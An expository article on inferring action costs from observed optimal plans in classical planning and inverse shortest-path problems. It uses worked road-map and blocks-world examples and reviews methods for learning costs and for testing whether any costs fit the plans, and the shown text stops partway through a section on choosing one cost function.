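# Inferring Action Costs from Optimal Plans, and Testing Whether the Costs Reproduce Them

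## Plans, costs and the inverse problem

Learning action costs from plans means inferring, from an agent's behavior, how much each available action costs it. The agent can be a person, a firm or a piece of software, and the cost can be time, money, effort or dislike. For example, a record of a driver's trips shows where she started, which roads she took and where she arrived, but not why she chose those roads. If she always takes the route that she judges to have the lowest total cost, each trip is evidence about her costs, because she must have judged every other route between the same two places to cost at least as much.

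The route that costs a driver least need not be the fastest. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, a study that tracked travellers by GPS for eight weeks, about 34% of trips exactly followed the route that a model predicted to be fastest. The share rose to about 40% when differences of up to a tenth still counted as a match. Even these figures may overstate how much driving time matters to drivers, since many short trips have hardly any feasible alternative and drivers would take the same route whatever they cared about. The remaining drivers may have been bad at minimising, or they may have been minimising something other than time, such as a mixture of minutes, tolls and awkward junctions. Comparing their routes with the fastest ones cannot show which explanation is right. An observer who infers costs from plans assumes that drivers minimise something and tries to find out what it is.

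### States, actions and plans

The vocabulary comes from classical planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal when the outcome of each action is certain. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a map of six places, A to F, joined by seven roads. Treated as one-way streets, the roads are A→B, B→D, A→C, C→D, C→E, E→F and D→F.

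A *state* describes the facts relevant to the task at one moment. On the map, it is the driver's position. An *action* turns one state into another. Driving the road A→B moves her from A to B, and she can do it only when she is at A. A *planning task* consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions with known effects. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal. To get from A to F, the driver can take A→C→E→F, A→C→D→F or A→B→D→F. If an observer sees her take one of these, the other two are its *alternative plans*, meaning the other plans that solve the same task.

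A *cost function* assigns a number to each action, and the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs. A plan is an *optimal plan* if no alternative has a lower cost. If several plans tie for the lowest cost, all of them are optimal.

The same definitions in notation use STRIPS, a standard format for planning tasks. A state s is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it adds, add(a), and facts it deletes, del(a). The agent can perform a in s only if s contains every fact in pre(a), and the resulting state is

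γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

For the road A→B, the precondition is "at A", the deleted fact is "at A" and the added fact is "at B". A sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ) is a plan if the agent can perform each action in the state that the earlier ones produce, and if the final state contains all the facts in the goal. With a cost function c,

c(π) = Σ c(aᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n,

and π is optimal if c(π) ≤ c(π′) for every alternative plan π′.

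Summing action costs is a strong assumption because it gives each action the same cost whenever the agent performs it and whatever came before. Such a cost function cannot represent a driver who minds the third red light more than the first, or one who likes the ring road at midnight but loathes it at eight in the morning. A modeller can often fix this by splitting an action in two ("ring road, rush hour" and "ring road, night"), but must then learn more costs from the same trips.

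### The forward problem and its inverse

In ordinary planning, called the *forward problem*, the costs are the input and the plan is the output. Suppose the driver cares only about distance, and the roads have these lengths in kilometres: A→B 3, B→D 3, A→C 2, C→D 2, C→E 2, E→F 3 and D→F 1. The route from A to D is 6 km through B and 4 km through C, so a route planner returns A→C→D. The route from A to F is 7 km through C and E, 5 km through C and D, and 7 km through B and D, so the planner returns A→C→D→F.

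The *inverse problem* is to infer the costs from the plans. Suppose the observer sees the driver go from A to D by A→B→D, and from A to F by A→C→E→F. Neither route is the shortest, so she cannot be minimising distance alone. The observer has to find costs that would make both routes optimal.

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, take the contrast between forward and inverse problems from the study of physical systems. There, a forward problem is to predict observable quantities from a model's parameters, and an inverse problem is to infer the parameters from the observations. In optimization, the observation is an optimal decision, and the parameters include costs. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in a review also titled *Inverse Optimization*, distinguish two purposes for solving inverse problems. One is to design incentives, as when a road authority looks for tolls that would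 make its preferred routes the cheapest. The other is to estimate the preferences behind decisions that people have already made. The mathematics overlaps heavily, but the authority chooses the tolls, while an estimate of a driver's preferences can be wrong because she had them before anyone tried to infer them.

### What the observer has to know

In the version that Morales and colleagues define, the observer knows every action and its effects, as well as each plan's start state, goal and complete sequence of actions, but not the cost function. The observer also doesn't need to know the total cost of any plan. Earlier work, such as Gregory and Lindsay's *Domain Model Acquisition in Domains with Action Costs* (2016), learned costs from plans recorded with their totals. This difference matters more when the costs stand for preferences, which can't be measured directly the way a car journey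 can be timed.

The observer needs to know the goal because it determines which plans count as alternatives. Suppose a driver takes the route A→B→D. If her goal was to reach D, she could have taken A→C→D instead, and the observer may conclude that A→C→D had no lower cost for her. If she also had to deliver a parcel at B, A→C→D would not have achieved her goal, and the observer cannot draw that conclusion. The observer also needs to know which actions were available. If the road C→D was closed that day, her avoiding it is no evidence of how much she dislikes it. A mistake about the goal or the available actions adds a false comparison to the data, which the inferred costs then have to fit.

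Morales and colleagues also assume that all the plans share one cost function, although their starts and goals may differ. A trip to D can therefore help in inferring the costs of a trip to F. This assumption is sensible for one driver over a few weeks but doubtful for a whole city of drivers. *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025) relaxes it by giving each observed path its own cost vector and looking for a compact description of how those vectors vary.

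Finally, Morales and colleagues consider only simple plans, which never pass through the same state twice, so every plan has a finite number of alternatives. Without this restriction, a driver on two-way streets could circle the block any number of times before arriving, and there would be infinitely many alternatives.

### What the two trips establish

On the seven-road map, the plan A→B→D has one alternative and A→C→E→F has two. If both observed plans are optimal, each must cost no more than any of its alternatives, which gives three inequalities. c(AB) denotes the cost of the road A→B, and likewise for the other roads.

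| Task | Observed plan | Alternative plan | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | A→B→D | A→C→D | c(AB) + c(BD) ≤ c(AC) + c(CD) |
| A to F | A→C→E→F | A→B→D→F | c(AC) + c(CE) + c(EF) ≤ c(AB) + c(BD) + c(DF) |
| A to F | A→C→E→F | A→C→D→F | c(AC) + c(CE) + c(EF) ≤ c(AC) + c(CD) + c(DF) |

These inequalities are the only evidence about the costs. A cost function makes both trips optimal exactly when it satisfies all of them. The road lengths above do not, since the trip to D would require 6 ≤ 4.

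When two plans share an action, its cost drops out of the comparison. Both A→C→E→F and A→C→D→F begin with the road A→C, so the last row of the table reduces to c(CE) + c(EF) ≤ c(CD) + c(DF), and the driver's choice between those routes gives no evidence about the cost of A→C. In the extreme case, a trip from E to F can be made only one way, so it yields no inequality and is compatible with any costs, and observing more such trips would not narrow them down. The short trips in the GPS study have the same problem.

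The explanations of the two trips also constrain each other. Low costs on A→B and B→D help to explain why the driver took that route to D, but they also lower the total cost of A→B→D→F, a route she did not take to F. How low those two costs can be therefore depends partly on the cost of D→F, so a road she never used can be as informative as one she did.

One row of the table is redundant. If going through B is a cheapest way to reach D, then A→B→D→F costs no more than A→C→D→F, because both routes end with the road from D to F. So if A→C→E→F costs no more than A→B→D→F, it also costs no more than A→C→D→F. Removing one of three inequalities makes little difference, but on a real road network the list of alternatives can be enormous, and much of it may be redundant.

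The one-way streets keep the example small. If traffic could run in both directions, the driver would have one more route to D, by way of C, E and F, and one more to F, A→B→D→C→E→F. The reverse direction of each road would also have its own cost.

### Where the problem comes from

According to Ahuja and Orlin, geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems, and two papers by the Belgian mathematicians Didier Burton and Philippe Toint drew the interest of optimisation researchers. Heuberger's 2004 survey, *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, dates the first investigation of an inverse shortest path problem to 1992, the year of the earlier paper, *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*. Burton and Toint (1992) wrote there that they knew of no other method designed for this problem.

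Burton and Toint had two applications in mind, one of which was traffic. Road planners commonly assume that drivers take the shortest route, and they have their own estimates of what each road costs to use. But the cost of a route "in the user's mind", as Burton and Toint put it, is complex and often differs from the planners' estimate. If the planners know some of the routes that drivers actually use, they can make the smallest changes to their estimates that make those routes the shortest.

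Their other application was seismic tomography, which uses earthquake waves to study the earth's interior. A geologist divides the ground into cells and treats the time a wave takes to pass from one cell to the next as the cost of that step. The first waves to reach a surface station have taken the fastest path, and the geologist tries to reconstruct the underground transmission times from such observations.

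The two applications are mathematically alike but differ in what makes an answer correct. The transmission time between two cells is a physical quantity that someone could in principle measure by drilling, but there is no comparable way to check an estimate of how much a driver dislikes a junction.

Burton and Toint stated the condition for any number of observed paths. For each observed path p, and every other path q with the same origin and destination,

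Σ c(a) over the roads in q ≥ Σ c(a) over the roads in p,

with no cost below zero. This is the condition behind the table above, written for a network of any size. They warned that the number of such inequalities can grow exponentially, and they expected a good many to be redundant.

Morales and colleagues, most of them at J.P. Morgan AI Research, posed the question in 2024 for planning tasks in general. One of their motives is again driving. A navigation tool that estimates driving times from distances could improve its estimates by observing where its users go. The other motive is personal finance. An earlier system for generating realistic financial plans gave likelier actions lower costs, so saving $5 on memberships had a lower cost than raising one's salary by $1,000, but its designers did not explain in detail how to obtain such costs from data. Records of how people save and spend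 as they work toward their financial goals could supply them.

A planning task is itself a shortest path problem, with states in place of towns and actions in place of roads. It differs from a road network mainly in scale, but also in that the same action may be available in thousands of states, whereas each road leaves from one place. A robot can lift a block off the table wherever the other blocks are, and the lift has the same cost every time, so many of the "roads" between states share one cost. Burton and Toint had already treated networks with linearly correlated costs in *On the use of an inverse shortest paths algorithm*, their 1994 sequel, again motivated by traffic and seismic waves. Morales and colleagues also require every cost to be a whole number of at least 1, whereas Burton and Toint allow any number from zero upwards.

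Inverse reinforcement learning is a better-known relative of this problem in machine learning. It infers a reward function from behaviour, usually where actions have uncertain outcomes. Classical planning leaves out the uncertainty, which makes it easier to see what a record of behaviour can establish. In the driver's case, the first question is which costs on the seven roads explain both of her trips. The second is whether a route planner, given those costs and the same two starts and destinations, would return A→B→D and A→C→E→F or a route she never drove.

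## Learning costs from plan totals and from optimality alone

If the record of the trips includes the total cost of each trip, each total gives an equation in the costs of the seven roads. If the observer knows only that each trip was optimal, each alternative plan gives an inequality in those costs.

### Equations and inequalities

Suppose the driver's trip from A to D by A→B→D had a total cost of 2, and her trip from A to F by A→C→E→F had a total cost of 3. Then

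c(AB) + c(BD) = 2,

c(AC) + c(CE) + c(EF) = 3.

Two equations are usually too few to determine five unknown costs. If the costs are whole numbers from zero upwards, 30 combinations fit. If each cost must be at least 1, as Morales and colleagues require, all five roads must cost 1, because the totals are so small. With the same minimum, 7,714 combinations would fit if the totals were 20 and 30. The roads C→D and D→F appear in neither equation, so their costs could be anything.

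Optimality brings in the roads that the driver didn't use. The two inequalities that remain after dropping the redundant one are

c(AB) + c(BD) ≤ c(AC) + c(CD),

c(AC) + c(CE) + c(EF) ≤ c(AB) + c(BD) + c(DF),

and between them they contain all seven roads. C→D and D→F are only on the right-hand sides, so optimality can put a lower limit on their costs but never an upper one. It also fixes no absolute size, because doubling all seven costs leaves both inequalities true. An observer who has the totals as well can go further. The second inequality becomes 3 ≤ 2 + c(DF), so D→F must cost at least 1 in whatever unit the totals use.

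In general, let n(π, a) be the number of times that action a occurs in plan π. A plan with a known total T gives

Σ n(π, a) c(a) = T, summed over all actions a,

while an optimal plan π gives, for each alternative plan π′,

Σ [n(π′, a) − n(π, a)] c(a) ≥ 0.

Because the right-hand side is zero, no number of optimal plans can determine the scale of the costs. Plan totals can determine every cost if there are as many independent equations as actions.

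Totals also require fewer assumptions about the agent. If a driver gets lost, an observer who timed her trip can still use it without knowing where she was going or which other roads were open. To use optimality, the observer has to know both, and has to be right that no available route was faster.

### Learning actions and costs together

Gregory and Lindsay's *Domain Model Acquisition in Domains with Action Costs* introduced NLOCM, a system that takes action sequences with the total cost of each and learns how the actions work and what they cost. In one test domain, where trucks deliver packages, picking up or dropping a package costs 1 and driving costs the length of the road.

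NLOCM begins by running two earlier programs, LOCM2 and LOP. LOCM2 learns the structure of the actions by describing each type of object as a machine with a few states. A package, for example, is either at a location or in a truck, and the pick-up action takes it from one state to the other. LOP then looks for fixed facts, such as which places have a road between them. It makes plans with the learned model and compares them with optimal plans in the data. If its own plan is shorter, the model probably lacks a restriction. Lindsay (2021) notes that these optimal plans can be impractical to supply, particularly when people write the action sequences by hand. NLOCM can still continue without LOP's results.

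Next, NLOCM assigns an unknown whole-number cost to each specific action, such as truck 2 driving from place 3 to place 1, and writes one equation for each plan. An action that occurs in several plans for the same map has the same unknown cost in all of them.

Solving these equations would be enough for planning only on that map. To learn costs that carry over to other maps, NLOCM must also determine what each action's cost depends on. The driving action involves a truck, a starting place, a destination and the truck's spare capacity, and its cost could depend on any of the 16 subsets of these four. To favor simple explanations, NLOCM scores each subset it uses as the number of items in it plus one, and searches for a solution with a low total score. It starts with a fixed cost for each kind of action, and allows more complicated costs only if a constraint solver, a program that searches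 for values satisfying a set of conditions, finds no solution. For the trucks, the correct answer is a fixed cost for picking up, a fixed cost for dropping, and a driving cost that depends on the start and the destination.

Gregory and Lindsay tested NLOCM on 37 standard planning domains. In most of them, every action costs 1. The training plans were random walks, typically 100 walks of ten steps for each problem, so they had no goal and were not optimal. NLOCM recovered the costs without error in 35 domains. Two of these, the trucks domain and one about lifts, needed different data, and NLOCM succeeded in both with 250 walks of four steps. The solver had found no answer for the trucks domain with ten-step walks.

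One of the two failures occurred in a version of the card game Freecell in which a hand alternately picks up a card and puts one down, so every ten-step walk contained five of each action. NLOCM inferred that putting a card down costs 2 and picking one up costs nothing. The true cost of each is 1, but both sets of costs give every walk a total of 10, so the totals could not distinguish them. NLOCM's preference for simplicity also favored the wrong answer, which needs costs for only three kinds of action, while the right one needs them for eight. When Gregory and Lindsay used walks with an odd number of steps, NLOCM found the right costs.

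NLOCM's other failure was in a woodworking domain, where it made costs depend on more details than necessary even after training on 1,000 one-step plans. The total cost of a one-step plan is the cost of its action, so there was hardly anything left to infer.

Records of single steps are more useful when an action's cost varies with the situation. Lanchas, Jiménez and colleagues (2007), in *Learning action durations from executions*, recorded the state, the action and the time taken at every step as a simulated robot arm stacked blocks. A program used these records to build a regression tree for each action, which predicts the action's duration through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. In one version of the simulation, picking up a block took 3 units of time, or 20 if the block was heavy, 8 if the arm was blocked and 30 if both were true. A method that learns one number per action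 could not have represented these durations, but after 50 practice problems the tree gave all four exactly. When the durations also varied at random, the trees gave averages. Planners that used the trees generally found quicker plans, although one planner could not solve some of the problems within two hours because the trees made them more complex.

### Learning only what the data settle

When several cost functions fit the totals, NLOCM chooses the simplest, which can be wrong, as the Freecell example shows. *Learning cost action planning models with perfect precision via constraint propagation* (Garrido, 2023) gives priority to avoiding such errors. Its method turns observed plans into constraints, then uses constraint propagation to remove the values they rule out. For example, if every cost is a whole number of at least 1, a total of 2 for A→B→D means that A→B must cost 1. A total of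 20 leaves every value from 1 to 19 possible, so a cautious learner would not choose any of them.

Garrido's method has perfect precision, meaning that everything it learns is correct for both the original observations and future ones. A method could achieve this by learning very little, so the amount it learns also matters. In experiments on 20 domains, Garrido's method learned about as much as two established systems, ARMS and FAMA, and sometimes more.

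Morales and colleagues object to judging learned models mainly by how closely they match the original ones, which they say is how researchers have evaluated both NLOCM and Garrido's method. A planner can produce the same plans from two different models, yet a difference in a single cost can be enough to change its plans.

### When no costs fit the totals exactly

If the totals contain errors, there may be no cost function that satisfies all the equations. Hayton, Gregory and colleagues, in *Best-Fit Action-Cost Domain Model Acquisition and its Application to Authorship*, adapted NLOCM to this case by adding an error term E to each plan's equation,

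E + Σ n(π, a) c(a) = T,

and looking for the costs that make the total error as small as possible.

The first tests of the new version used the three domains that had been hardest for NLOCM: trucks, lifts and woodworking. The errors were 8% to 16% of the totals. Exact costs exist in all three domains, so these errors came from the search, not the data. An approximate answer may still be better than none, but a remaining error does not prove that the totals were inconsistent.

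Hayton and colleagues mainly applied their method to stories, where the "cost" of a scene was how tense viewers found it. Ten people each watched two episodes of the cartoon *Scooby-Doo* and moved a mouse along a scale from 0 to 100 as the tension rose and fell, which gave four ratings for each of five episodes. The fitted tension of a whole episode differed from the viewers' average by about 2% to 13%. The fit was worse for individual parts. For example, viewers rated the tension of the fourth episode's introduction at 33, but the fitted value was 102. Hayton and colleagues tested the model on the same episodes they had used to fit it, so these figures do not show how well it would predict the tension of a new one.

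### When totals are available

Totals usually come from a clock or a bill rather than from viewers' ratings, but clocks and bills can't measure preferences or probabilities.

In the household finance example of Morales and colleagues, the cost of an action is how reluctant or unlikely the household is to take it. A bank statement would show what the actions achieve, such as $5 saved on memberships or $1,000 added to a salary, but not their costs. Optimality can still provide some evidence of these costs. If the household cancels three memberships when a pay rise would also have met its goal, an observer who knows that both were possible can infer that the three cancellations together had no higher cost than the rise.

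A total that is easy to measure may not be what people minimize when they choose a plan. Many trips in the GPS study did not follow the predicted fastest route, so a system that learned from trip times could learn the correct time for every road and still recommend routes that drivers avoid. An observer could instead ask drivers to rate whole trips, as Hayton and colleagues did with viewers, but would then have to handle errors in the ratings.

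### Predicting costs from known examples

A navigation company may also want to know how road costs change with the weather or the time of day. Mandi, Foschini and colleagues studied this problem in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*. Their training data pair features, such as a weather forecast, with the true action costs in those conditions. A model learns to predict the costs from the features, and a planner uses the predictions to make a plan.

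The usual way to train such a model is to minimise the squared errors in its predictions. Decision-focused learning tries to minimise regret instead, which is the extra cost of acting on the predictions. If c is the true cost function, ĉ the predicted one, and π*(c) an optimal plan under c, then

regret = c(π*(ĉ)) − c(π*(c)).

For example, suppose the true costs are the road lengths given earlier, so the best route from A to D is the 4 km route through C. A model that predicts double the true length for every road has large errors but no regret, because the planner still chooses the route through C. Another model might get six roads right but predict 5 km for C→D instead of 2 km. Its squared errors add up to only 9, compared with 40 for the first model, but the planner now takes the 6 km route through B, so the regret is 2 km.

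Regret is hard to minimise directly because it gives no useful gradient for training. A small change in the predicted costs usually leaves the plan as it was, but sometimes changes it abruptly. Mandi and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on regret that is easier to work with. Their calculations can produce negative costs, which planners do not accept. One remedy is to add the same amount to every cost. This worked almost perfectly in a test on a grid where the agent could move only up or right, but every route across such a grid has the same number of steps, so the addition could not change which was cheapest. Where plans differ in length, it raises the total cost of longer plans more.

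The best version of the method also penalises predictions that lead to negative costs. In seven small delivery and Mars rover problems, it had lower regret than a model trained on squared errors. In one delivery problem, regret fell from 7.7% of the optimal cost to 5.1%. Training this way takes a lot of computation because it calls the planner repeatedly. For one larger rover problem, it took more than two and a half hours instead of about four minutes.

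The training data for decision-focused learning already contain the costs that an observer of the driver is trying to find, so the method does not solve the inverse problem. It forecasts known kinds of cost in new conditions and does not use anyone's behaviour as evidence. The observer could not calculate the regret, because it depends on the true costs. The table compares this setting with the others.

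| Data needed | What the method learns | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| State, action and duration at every step (Lanchas and colleagues) | Durations that can depend on the state | Durations in situations unlike those in the records |
| Action sequences and their total costs (NLOCM, Garrido, Hayton and colleagues) | Costs in the unit of the totals | Costs of unused actions, unless they share a cost with used ones; how to divide a total among actions that always occur together |
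| Optimal plans, with their starts, goals and available actions (Morales and colleagues) | Comparisons between plans, which also limit the costs of some unused actions | The absolute size of the costs, and often their ratios |
| Features paired with true costs (Mandi and colleagues) | A way to predict costs in new conditions | The costs of an agent who reveals only her plans |

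## Testing whether any cost function fits the plans

The driver's trips A→B→D and A→C→E→F can both be optimal. If every road costs 1, both routes to D cost 2 and all three routes to F cost 3. For some other sets of plans, no costs above zero make every plan optimal, so an observer should check that such costs exist before choosing among them.

### Two plans that contradict each other

Morales and colleagues prove this with a smaller map. It has three places and the roads A→B, A→C, B→C and C→B. A driver goes from A to B by way of C, although there is a direct road to B. On another day she goes from A to C by way of B, although there is a direct road to C. If both trips were optimal, then

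c(AC) + c(CB) ≤ c(AB),

c(AB) + c(BC) ≤ c(AC).

The first inequality makes the road A→B dearer than A→C, and the second makes it cheaper. In full,

c(AB) < c(AB) + c(BC) ≤ c(AC) < c(AC) + c(CB) ≤ c(AB),

so A→B would have to cost less than itself. Either trip alone is easy to explain. For example, if A→B costs 2 and the other roads cost 1, the detour through C ties with the direct road.

The same argument works for any two observed plans π₁ and π₂ if π₁ has an alternative π₁′ made up of some but not all of the actions in π₂, and π₂ has an alternative π₂′ made up of some but not all of those in π₁. Then

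c(π₁) ≤ c(π₁′) < c(π₂) ≤ c(π₂′) < c(π₁).

The printed proof has slips in its indices, but the argument is sound.

An observer might have noticed the problem without any algebra, because the driver reached C in two different ways. She took the direct road to C on her way to B, but went through B when C was her destination. Cizma and Linial (2020), in *Geodesic Geometry on Graphs*, call a set of routes consistent if it always connects the same two places in the same way. But consistency does not guarantee that some cost function fits the routes. Their counterexample is the Petersen graph, a network of ten places and fifteen two-way roads. They choose one route for every pair of places, and for five of the pairs the chosen route uses three roads even though a two-road route exists. Comparing these five routes with the shorter ones gives five inequalities. Adding the inequalities cancels most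 of the roads and leaves five whose total cost must be at most zero, which is impossible if every road has a positive cost. Any four of the five inequalities can hold together, so an observer who compared these trips two at a time would find nothing wrong.

Most networks allow conflicts of this kind. Cizma and Linial prove that every large network allows them if it stays connected after any two places are removed. No such conflict can arise on a network that can be drawn without crossings and with every place on the outer edge. These results don't show how often real drivers produce conflicts. They also assume a route for every pair of places, whereas an observer usually has routes for only a few pairs. *On the Structure of Unique Shortest Paths in Graphs* (2018) characterises the partial sets of routes for which some weights make every route the only shortest path between its endpoints.

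### Plans with redundant actions

A single plan can also fail on its own. In another example from Morales and colleagues, a robot arm has to put block A on block B. At the start, B is on A and D is on C. The arm lifts D off C and puts it on the table. Then it lifts B off A, puts B down, picks up A and stacks it on B. The last four actions would have been enough, so the six-action plan is optimal only if

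c(lift D off C) + c(put D down) ≤ 0.

Raising the costs of the other four actions doesn't help, because they occur in both plans. The two actions with D are *redundant* because the arm could leave them out and still reach the goal.

It could not leave out just one of them. If it skips the lift, it has nothing to put down, and if it skips putting the object down, its grip is still full when it gets to B. A search for redundant actions therefore has to consider sets of actions, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Bachor, Dekker and Behnke (2025), in *Is This Plan Necessarily Redundant?*, explain that testing the actions one at a time takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a plan is free of redundant sets is coNP-complete. They correct an older paper that called this problem NP-complete. A shortened plan is a quickly checked proof that the original had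 redundant actions, but nobody knows a type of proof that can be checked as quickly for every plan that has none.

*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) uses a planner to search for redundant actions. In the version that *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) describes, the planner goes through the original plan in order and either applies each action at its usual cost or skips it at no cost. An observer who doesn't know the costs can set them all to 1. An optimal planner will then return a shorter plan exactly when the original contains redundant actions.

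Redundant actions are common in plans from software built for speed. Salerno and colleagues found that half the actions were redundant in one planner's plans for a data-network domain, and 55% were redundant in another planner's plans for a hiking domain.

An observer who deletes the redundant actions and learns from the rest may have more than one way to do so. Salerno and colleagues give an abstract example that also works with lamps. Someone who wants three lamps on uses a shared switch to turn on lamps 1 and 2, turns both off again, and then turns on all three separately. Deleting the first two actions leaves a plan with nothing redundant, and so does keeping only the shared switch and the switch for lamp 3. The learned costs must make the shared switch at least as costly as the two separate ones together if the observer keeps the first plan, and at most as costly if he keeps the second,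 although the person's behaviour supports neither conclusion.

### One test for both failures

Both failures have the same algebraic form. For an observed plan π and an alternative π′, let

d(a) = n(π, a) − n(π′, a),

where n again counts how often action a occurs in a plan. If π is optimal, then Σ d(a) c(a) ≤ 0. The three-place map gives two such comparisons, one in each row.

| Comparison | A→B | A→C | B→C | C→B |
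|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C→B minus A→B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A→B→C minus A→C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With positive costs, the bottom row must have a total cost above zero. But the bottom row is the sum of two rows whose total costs are at most zero, so no positive costs fit the plans.

In other cases the observer may have to multiply the rows by different weights before adding them. Let D be the matrix of all the rows, c the column of costs and λ the column of weights, none of them negative. If

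λᵀD has no negative entry and at least one positive one,

then λᵀDc is above zero for any positive costs, while optimality requires it to be at most zero. Such a λ is an *infeasibility certificate*, a proof that no positive costs fit, which anyone can check by addition.

It is less obvious that a certificate exists whenever no positive costs fit. This follows from the theorem of the alternative, which Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, states in a form that covers 60 special cases. The costs have to satisfy Dc ≤ 0, and −c < 0 in every entry. According to the theorem, either some c does so, or there are non-negative weights λ for the first group of inequalities and μ for the second, with μ not all zero, such that

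λᵀD − μᵀ = 0.

Then μᵀ = λᵀD, so λᵀD has no negative entries and at least one positive entry. Either the costs or the certificate exists, but not both.

Ball's proof also gives a way to find the weights, by eliminating one unknown cost at a time. On the three-place map, c(AB) must be at least c(AC) + c(CB) and at most c(AC) − c(BC). Some value of c(AB) satisfies both limits only if c(CB) + c(BC) ≤ 0. Every step adds multiples of earlier inequalities, so the multiples used to reach a contradiction are the weights. For this map, both weights are 1. For the blocks, one comparison with weight 1 is enough, because its row has a 1 for each of the two actions with D and zeros elsewhere. For the Petersen graph, each of the five comparisons needs weight 1.

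A certificate can also be understood without algebra. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, and the agent carries out each observed plan as many times as its weights indicate. If she switched to the alternatives, she would reach the same goals, use no action more often, and use at least one action less often. On the three-place map, she could replace her two detours with the two direct roads and save the trips between B and C.

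Since the test only counts actions, it also catches a failure that a search for redundant actions would miss. Suppose someone paints a wall, scratches the paint while putting up a shelf, and then touches up the scratch. He can't leave out any of these actions, but he would not have needed the touch-up if he had put up the shelf before painting. His plan therefore cannot be optimal under any positive costs.

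The two trips on the seven-road map pass the test. The driver never used C→D or D→F, so no row has a positive entry for either road, and any comparison with a negative entry for one of them must have weight zero. All three comparisons have such an entry, so none can be part of a certificate. In general, an alternative containing an action that no observed plan uses cannot contribute to a certificate, because the observer can always explain why the agent avoided the alternative by assigning that action a high cost.

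An observer can prove that no costs fit the plans without listing every alternative. A certificate based on a few alternatives is conclusive, because adding more inequalities cannot remove a contradiction. Finding costs that satisfy a partial list doesn't prove that they fit the plans, because an alternative missing from the list may have a lower total cost.

The test is harder to pass if each observed plan must cost strictly less than every alternative. In that case, there is no solution if some weighting λ, with weights not all zero, makes every entry of λᵀD zero. Cizma and Linial give an example with six places on two rings of three, joined by three link roads. With equal costs, all the chosen routes are optimal, but some of them tie with others. No costs can make them the only optimal routes, because the first ring would have to cost both less and more in total than the second.

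### Whole numbers and zeros

Morales and colleagues require whole-number costs, while the test allows any positive real numbers, but the answer is the same either way. If some positive real costs fit, there is no certificate. Since the entries of D are whole numbers and Ball's theorem holds for fractions as well as for real numbers, some positive fractions must then fit too. Multiplying them by a common denominator gives whole numbers of at least 1 and leaves every inequality true. For instance, costs of 1/2 and 1/3 become 3 and 2.

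This would not work if the observer also knew the plans' total costs. If a plan consists of one action performed twice and its total cost is 3, that action must cost 1.5, and rescaling would change the total.

If every action costs zero, every plan has a total cost of zero and is therefore optimal. Faragó, Szentesi and Szviatovszki (2003) rule out zeros for this reason in *Inverse optimization in high-speed networks*. They wanted to set weights on the links of a telecommunications network so that equipment choosing the route with the lowest total weight would follow the routes its designers had planned. If all the weights were zero, the planned routes would tie with every other route.

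Setting a few action costs to zero can be enough to hide a conflict. On the three-place map, both detours become optimal if B→C and C→B are free and the other two roads cost 1. The blocks plan becomes optimal if moving D is free. A certificate shows which actions would have to be free, namely those with positive entries in λᵀD, and the observer can then judge whether that is believable. A driver may hardly mind a short road between B and C, but if driving it has any positive cost, however small, her two detours cannot both be optimal.

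### What a failed test can mean

When the test fails, the comparisons with positive weights show which plans conflict, but not why. On the three-place map, the first thing to check is whether the direct roads were alternatives to the detours. The driver used each direct road on one of her trips, but a detour could be explained by a road closure or a delivery on the way. Records of closures and deliveries would show whether either was the case.

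With the robot arm, the observer can try the shorter plan. If the arm then hits D, the model of its actions lacks a precondition. But correcting the model does not always help. Bachor and colleagues give the sequence a, b, c, a, b, a, c, g, where g stands for reaching the goal. The first c is redundant no matter which facts the actions require, add or delete.

If the direct roads were open and would have served her purpose, the driver may have made a mistake. A wrong turn is unlikely to recur on every trip, so repeated trips would help to identify one. A false belief could cause the same detour on every trip, for example if she doesn't know that the road A→B exists. The observer could show her the road and see whether she starts using it. If she knows about both direct roads and still makes both detours, a mistake is a poor explanation.

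Her costs may also have changed between the trips. Morales and colleagues suggest that learned costs could help detect both this kind of drift and unusual plans when new plans keep arriving. If the observer knows the dates, he can test earlier and later trips separately. The costs may instead vary with the situation. Heuberger points out that real travel times depend on many factors that a modeller may be unable to describe precisely. The observer therefore needs to know the hour, weather and traffic for each trip, so that he can compare trips made in similar conditions. If two people share the car, he also needs to know who was driving.

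Splitting the record in these ways makes the test easier to pass, even when the explanation is wrong. On a road map, any single route that never visits the same place twice can be made the lowest-cost route by raising the cost of every other road, so an observer who gives each trip its own costs will never find a conflict. A split should be supported by evidence other than the conflict it removes, such as a change of job or a second name on the insurance, and new trips should fit the same division. If no explanation holds up, the observer can look for costs that make as many of the plans as possible optimal, or allow for plans that cost somewhat more than the optimal one.

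## Choosing one cost function among those that fit

The driver's two trips are optimal if every road costs 1, but also under many other cost functions. If each road costs either 1 or 2, 47 of the 128 possible cost functions make both trips optimal. The trips give no reason to prefer one of the 47 to another, so an observer who wants a single answer has to add a rule for choosing it.

### Why many costs fit

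Some of the cost functions that fit differ only in their units, since multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes none of the driver's choices. An observer can fix the units by convention, for example by requiring the costs to add up to 1, as *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) does, or by using one cost that he already knows. In *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours*, Hasada and Honma (2026) inferred how much drivers in Hokkaido valued 51 destinations from 2,931 holiday tours. They knew the travel costs in money and assumed that drivers weigh a destination's value directly against them, so the inferred values were in money too.

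Fixing the unit only reduces the 47 cost functions on the seven-road map to 46, because "every road costs 1" and "every road costs 2" are the only two with the same ratios between road costs.

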